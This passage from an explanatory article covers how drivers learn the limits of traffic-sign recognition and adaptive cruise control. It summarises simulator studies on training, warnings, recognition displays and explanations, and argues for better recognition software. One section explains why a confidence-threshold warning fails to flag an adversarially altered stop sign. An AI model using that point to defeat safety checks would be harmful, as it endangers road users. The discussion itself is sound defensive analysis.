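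Other research gives more support for teaching drivers about limits. DeGuzman summarises a simulator experiment by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey in which people trained from an owner's manual took over faster than people with six months' experience of adaptive cruise control. In another experiment, drivers who knew that the system ignores stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. One limit that comes up often may therefore be worth teaching. For sign recognition, a good candidate is that the car may show the old speed limit at roadworks.

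### Who reads the manual?

Most carmakers rely on the owner's manual to teach drivers about these limits. DeGuzman notes that manuals typically list situations in which driver assistance may not work. She and Donmez based both videos on a single model, the 2021 Toyota Corolla, which suggests how much there is to learn about just two functions.

Manuals from different carmakers also describe adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance inconsistently, according to a review by Chengxin Zhang and five co-authors (2025). A driver who has learned what a function does in one car may therefore have to learn it again in the next.

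Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, cite earlier research in which about 40% of vehicle users did not read the manual and the rest read only half of it. Yet in the surveys that DeGuzman cites, reading the manual is one of the two most common ways of learning about driver assistance, along with trial and error. Both findings can be true if people only look up how to switch a function on, in which case few of them would see a paragraph on when the camera misreads signs.

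### A warning after five seconds

Parker, Zhang and colleagues, in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022), put 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 in a simulator and randomly assigned each to receive training, warnings, both or neither. The training took about ten minutes and explained the dangers of cyberattacks and how to respond. The warnings, a spoken message and a picture on the dashboard, came about five seconds after an attack began.

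Every driver experienced three attacks. In the first, the car played an emergency siren. In the second, it beeped and lit up two warning signs on the dashboard. In the third, the experimenter took control and repeatedly moved the car from one lane to the other.

Trained drivers were much more likely to pull over. Their odds of doing so were about 6.6 times higher than those of drivers who had neither training nor warnings, and about 52 times higher if they also received warnings. The second figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to about 470. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat each driver's three drives as if they came from three people. Warnings alone drew drivers' eyes to the dashboard but did not significantly increase pulling over.

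Parker and colleagues concluded that warnings capture drivers' attention but don't necessarily change their behaviour. The wording of the warnings may partly explain this. The message for the siren and the dashboard signs warned only that comfort and convenience might suffer and that there might be a distraction. Only the message about the lane changes told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over. The trained drivers, by contrast, had learned what to do.

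The route had no stop signs, and none of the attacks affected sign recognition. The warnings would also have come too late for a stop sign. At 50 km/h, a car covers 69 metres in five seconds, which is about the distance from which a driver can first read the sign. If the car failed to recognise the sign at that distance and gave its warning five seconds later, the driver would hear it at the stop line.

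### Why the car may have nothing to warn about

Parker and colleagues could time their warnings because they had launched the attacks themselves, but a real car has to detect that something is wrong before it can warn the driver.

One simple method is to warn the driver whenever the classifier's top answer has a low share. Suppose the car does this below 80%. The table uses the invented stop sign from earlier, with two further sets of invented scores:

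| Stop sign | "Stop" | "Speed limit 45" | "Yield" | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, in clear weather | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | No |
| Intact, in fog | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | Yes |
| Altered | 2.9% | 95.4% | 1.7% | No |

The method works in fog, where the classifier still chooses the right answer, but only narrowly. It fails on the altered sign because the alteration raises the wrong answer's score so much that its share is larger than the right answer's share was on the unaltered sign. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because at 90% the car would warn about the unaltered sign in clear weather and still not about the altered one.

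When an alteration hides a sign from the detector, the detector draws no box around it, so the classifier has nothing to score. The car then has the same information as it would on a road without a sign.

The car could still detect the error by comparing the camera's output with another source, such as a map that shows a stop sign at the junction. However, if the map is reliable enough, the car could use it to stop, which is safer than asking the driver to. Warnings make more sense when the car can't determine which source is right, for example when the map shows a stop sign that the council may have removed.

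Such a check would also produce false alarms. Suppose a car misses one stop sign in 2,000 and the check always catches the miss, but gives a false warning at 1% of the signs the car reads correctly. Over 2,000 stop signs, the driver would get about 20 false warnings and one real one.

Drivers seem to respond to how reliable a car's messages are. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 people drive a simulated Level 3 car with a voice assistant that described upcoming events. The information was always accurate for some drivers and only 67% accurate for others. Drivers with the accurate assistant took over faster when prompted.

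The researchers also varied how much the assistant said at once. One version described what was happening and gave the reason only if the driver asked, while the other gave both immediately. Drivers found the first version more natural, and with this version, accurate information made them more likely to comply with takeover requests. Hesitating is reasonable when the assistant is wrong a third of the time, but it delays the takeover when the request is genuine.

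At the moment sign recognition fails, only a warning, rather than training or an explanation, can help a Level 3 driver who isn't watching the road.

### Showing drivers what the car has recognised

Some participants in the study by Zhang, Chen and Xiong had wanted the car to show that it had recognised the stop sign.

Yang and colleagues tested a display of this kind with 18 people aged 20 to 25 in a simulated Level 2 car. A head-up display showed the road with a box around each object the software recognised. The researchers had trained the software to recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic cones. A comparison group drove the same routes without the display.

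After two drives, the people with the display had a better idea of what the software could recognise. The clearest difference was on motorcycles (p < .001), which the display had not boxed when the car passed them in the next lane. The groups also differed on bicycles, which never appeared in the drives, so people with the display may have generalised from what they had seen. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the car could deal safely with cones. By then everyone had met cones in their own lane, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the group without the display had learned from that.

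People with the display understood the system better, but when a car pulled out or cones appeared ahead, they took about as long to intervene as those without it. Some said afterwards that they had been looking at the display when the danger appeared. At 50 km/h, a driver who looks at a display for one second travels 14 metres without watching the road. The study was small and could have missed a moderate difference in intervention time in either direction.

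Drivers would find it harder to learn the limits of sign recognition from such a display. Yang's software never recognised motorcycles, so a driver who noticed a few without boxes could work out the rule. If a car recognises nearly all stop signs but misses one, the driver has no such rule to work out. A driver who checks the display closely enough to notice the miss has already seen the sign and could brake.

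The display would be more useful for speed limits, because the number stays on the dashboard after the car passes the sign. A driver who sees "80" in a village can correct the speed a few seconds later without much danger.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a simulator study of interfaces for silent failures. Its statistical models suggest that the interface could affect takeovers indirectly, through drivers' awareness of the situation. But drivers rated their own awareness, so some other difference between them could have affected both the ratings and the takeovers.

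### Explanations, right and wrong

An explanation tells the driver why the car is acting, for example that it is braking because a pedestrian is crossing. Li and colleagues tested explanations during adversarial attacks in their simulated Level 3 car. Each driver experienced more than one level of reliability, while the type of attack and the explanation varied between drivers. In the preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack.

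The preliminary difference between types of attack would make sense if explanations help most when the driver can already see that something is wrong. A sudden swerve makes people wonder why it happened, whereas a car that fails to brake for a stop sign seems at first to be driving normally. But this is a guess, and the difference may not hold up with more drivers.

A more basic problem is that an explanation based on a misread sign will also be wrong. If an alteration makes the car read a stop sign as "speed limit 45", the car might announce that it is continuing because the limit is 45. That will reassure a driver who hasn't seen the stop sign, although one who has will know at once that the car has made a mistake.

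Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied what wrong explanations do to people who can see that they are wrong. They showed 232 people, with an average age of just under 24, videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each participant watched nine scenes in three versions. The driving was identical in all three, and only the explanation changed:

| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving, 0 to 10 | Would rely on the car |
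|---|---|---|
| Correct action, correct reason | 5.16 | 36.5% |
| Correct action, wrong reason | 3.68 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.84 | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations lowered participants' confidence in the car's driving even though the driving had not changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. A passenger has good reason to worry if a car brakes correctly for a pedestrian but its explanation mentions a cyclist, because the car may have misidentified what was in front of it and braked correctly only by luck. Participants also lost more confidence when the wrongly described action would have caused an accident.

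The loss of confidence seems to have been mostly limited to the particular video, since participants' general trust in self-driving cars did not change significantly between the start and end of the study. These participants saw each scene three times with different explanations, so it is unclear how many people would catch such errors on a real journey. Kaufman and colleagues cite other research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system.

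A visibly wrong reading can make a driver more careful, if the driver is paying attention. It can also make the driver switch the function off, even if the car reads most signs correctly.

### Better-informed drivers or better recognition

Driver training, warnings and explanations all leave the driver to correct the car's mistakes. Carmakers could instead reduce the number of mistakes, for instance by training the software on more damaged and altered signs or by checking its answers against a map. The design of the software clearly matters, since the classifiers that Pavlitska and colleagues tested differed widely in how easily altered signs fooled them.

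Suppose, to use invented numbers, that cars miss 100 of 100,000 stop signs and drivers catch 70 of those misses, so 30 cars enter the junction without stopping. If training raises the number that drivers catch to 85, the total falls to 15. If better software instead cuts the misses to 10, at most 10 cars enter without stopping, even if drivers become so complacent that they catch none.

More reliable software could make drivers complacent. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which people monitored automation less well when it was highly reliable. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at 5,000 junctions has little reason to be ready to brake at the next one. In the example, though, a tenfold improvement in the software would reduce the number of cars entering the junction even if drivers stopped catching any misses, because they caught fewer than 90% of them to begin with. A smaller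 improvement might not make up for the lost vigilance. If misses fell only from 100 to 80 and drivers then caught half of them, 40 cars would enter the junction instead of 30.

Better recognition also protects people whom training would never reach, such as someone who borrows the car for a weekend or a Level 3 driver who is answering email. Other road users benefit too, and they have no control over whether the driver has been trained.

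However, nobody can promise a car that reads every sign. Software that resists the alterations its makers know about may still fail on a new one. Lu and colleagues found detectors hard to fool, but other alterations later fooled them. Improvements may also take years to reach most cars, because people keep their cars for a long time and some older models may never get an update. Owners of these cars can start checking the speed limit display now, and learning to do so takes much less than eight minutes.
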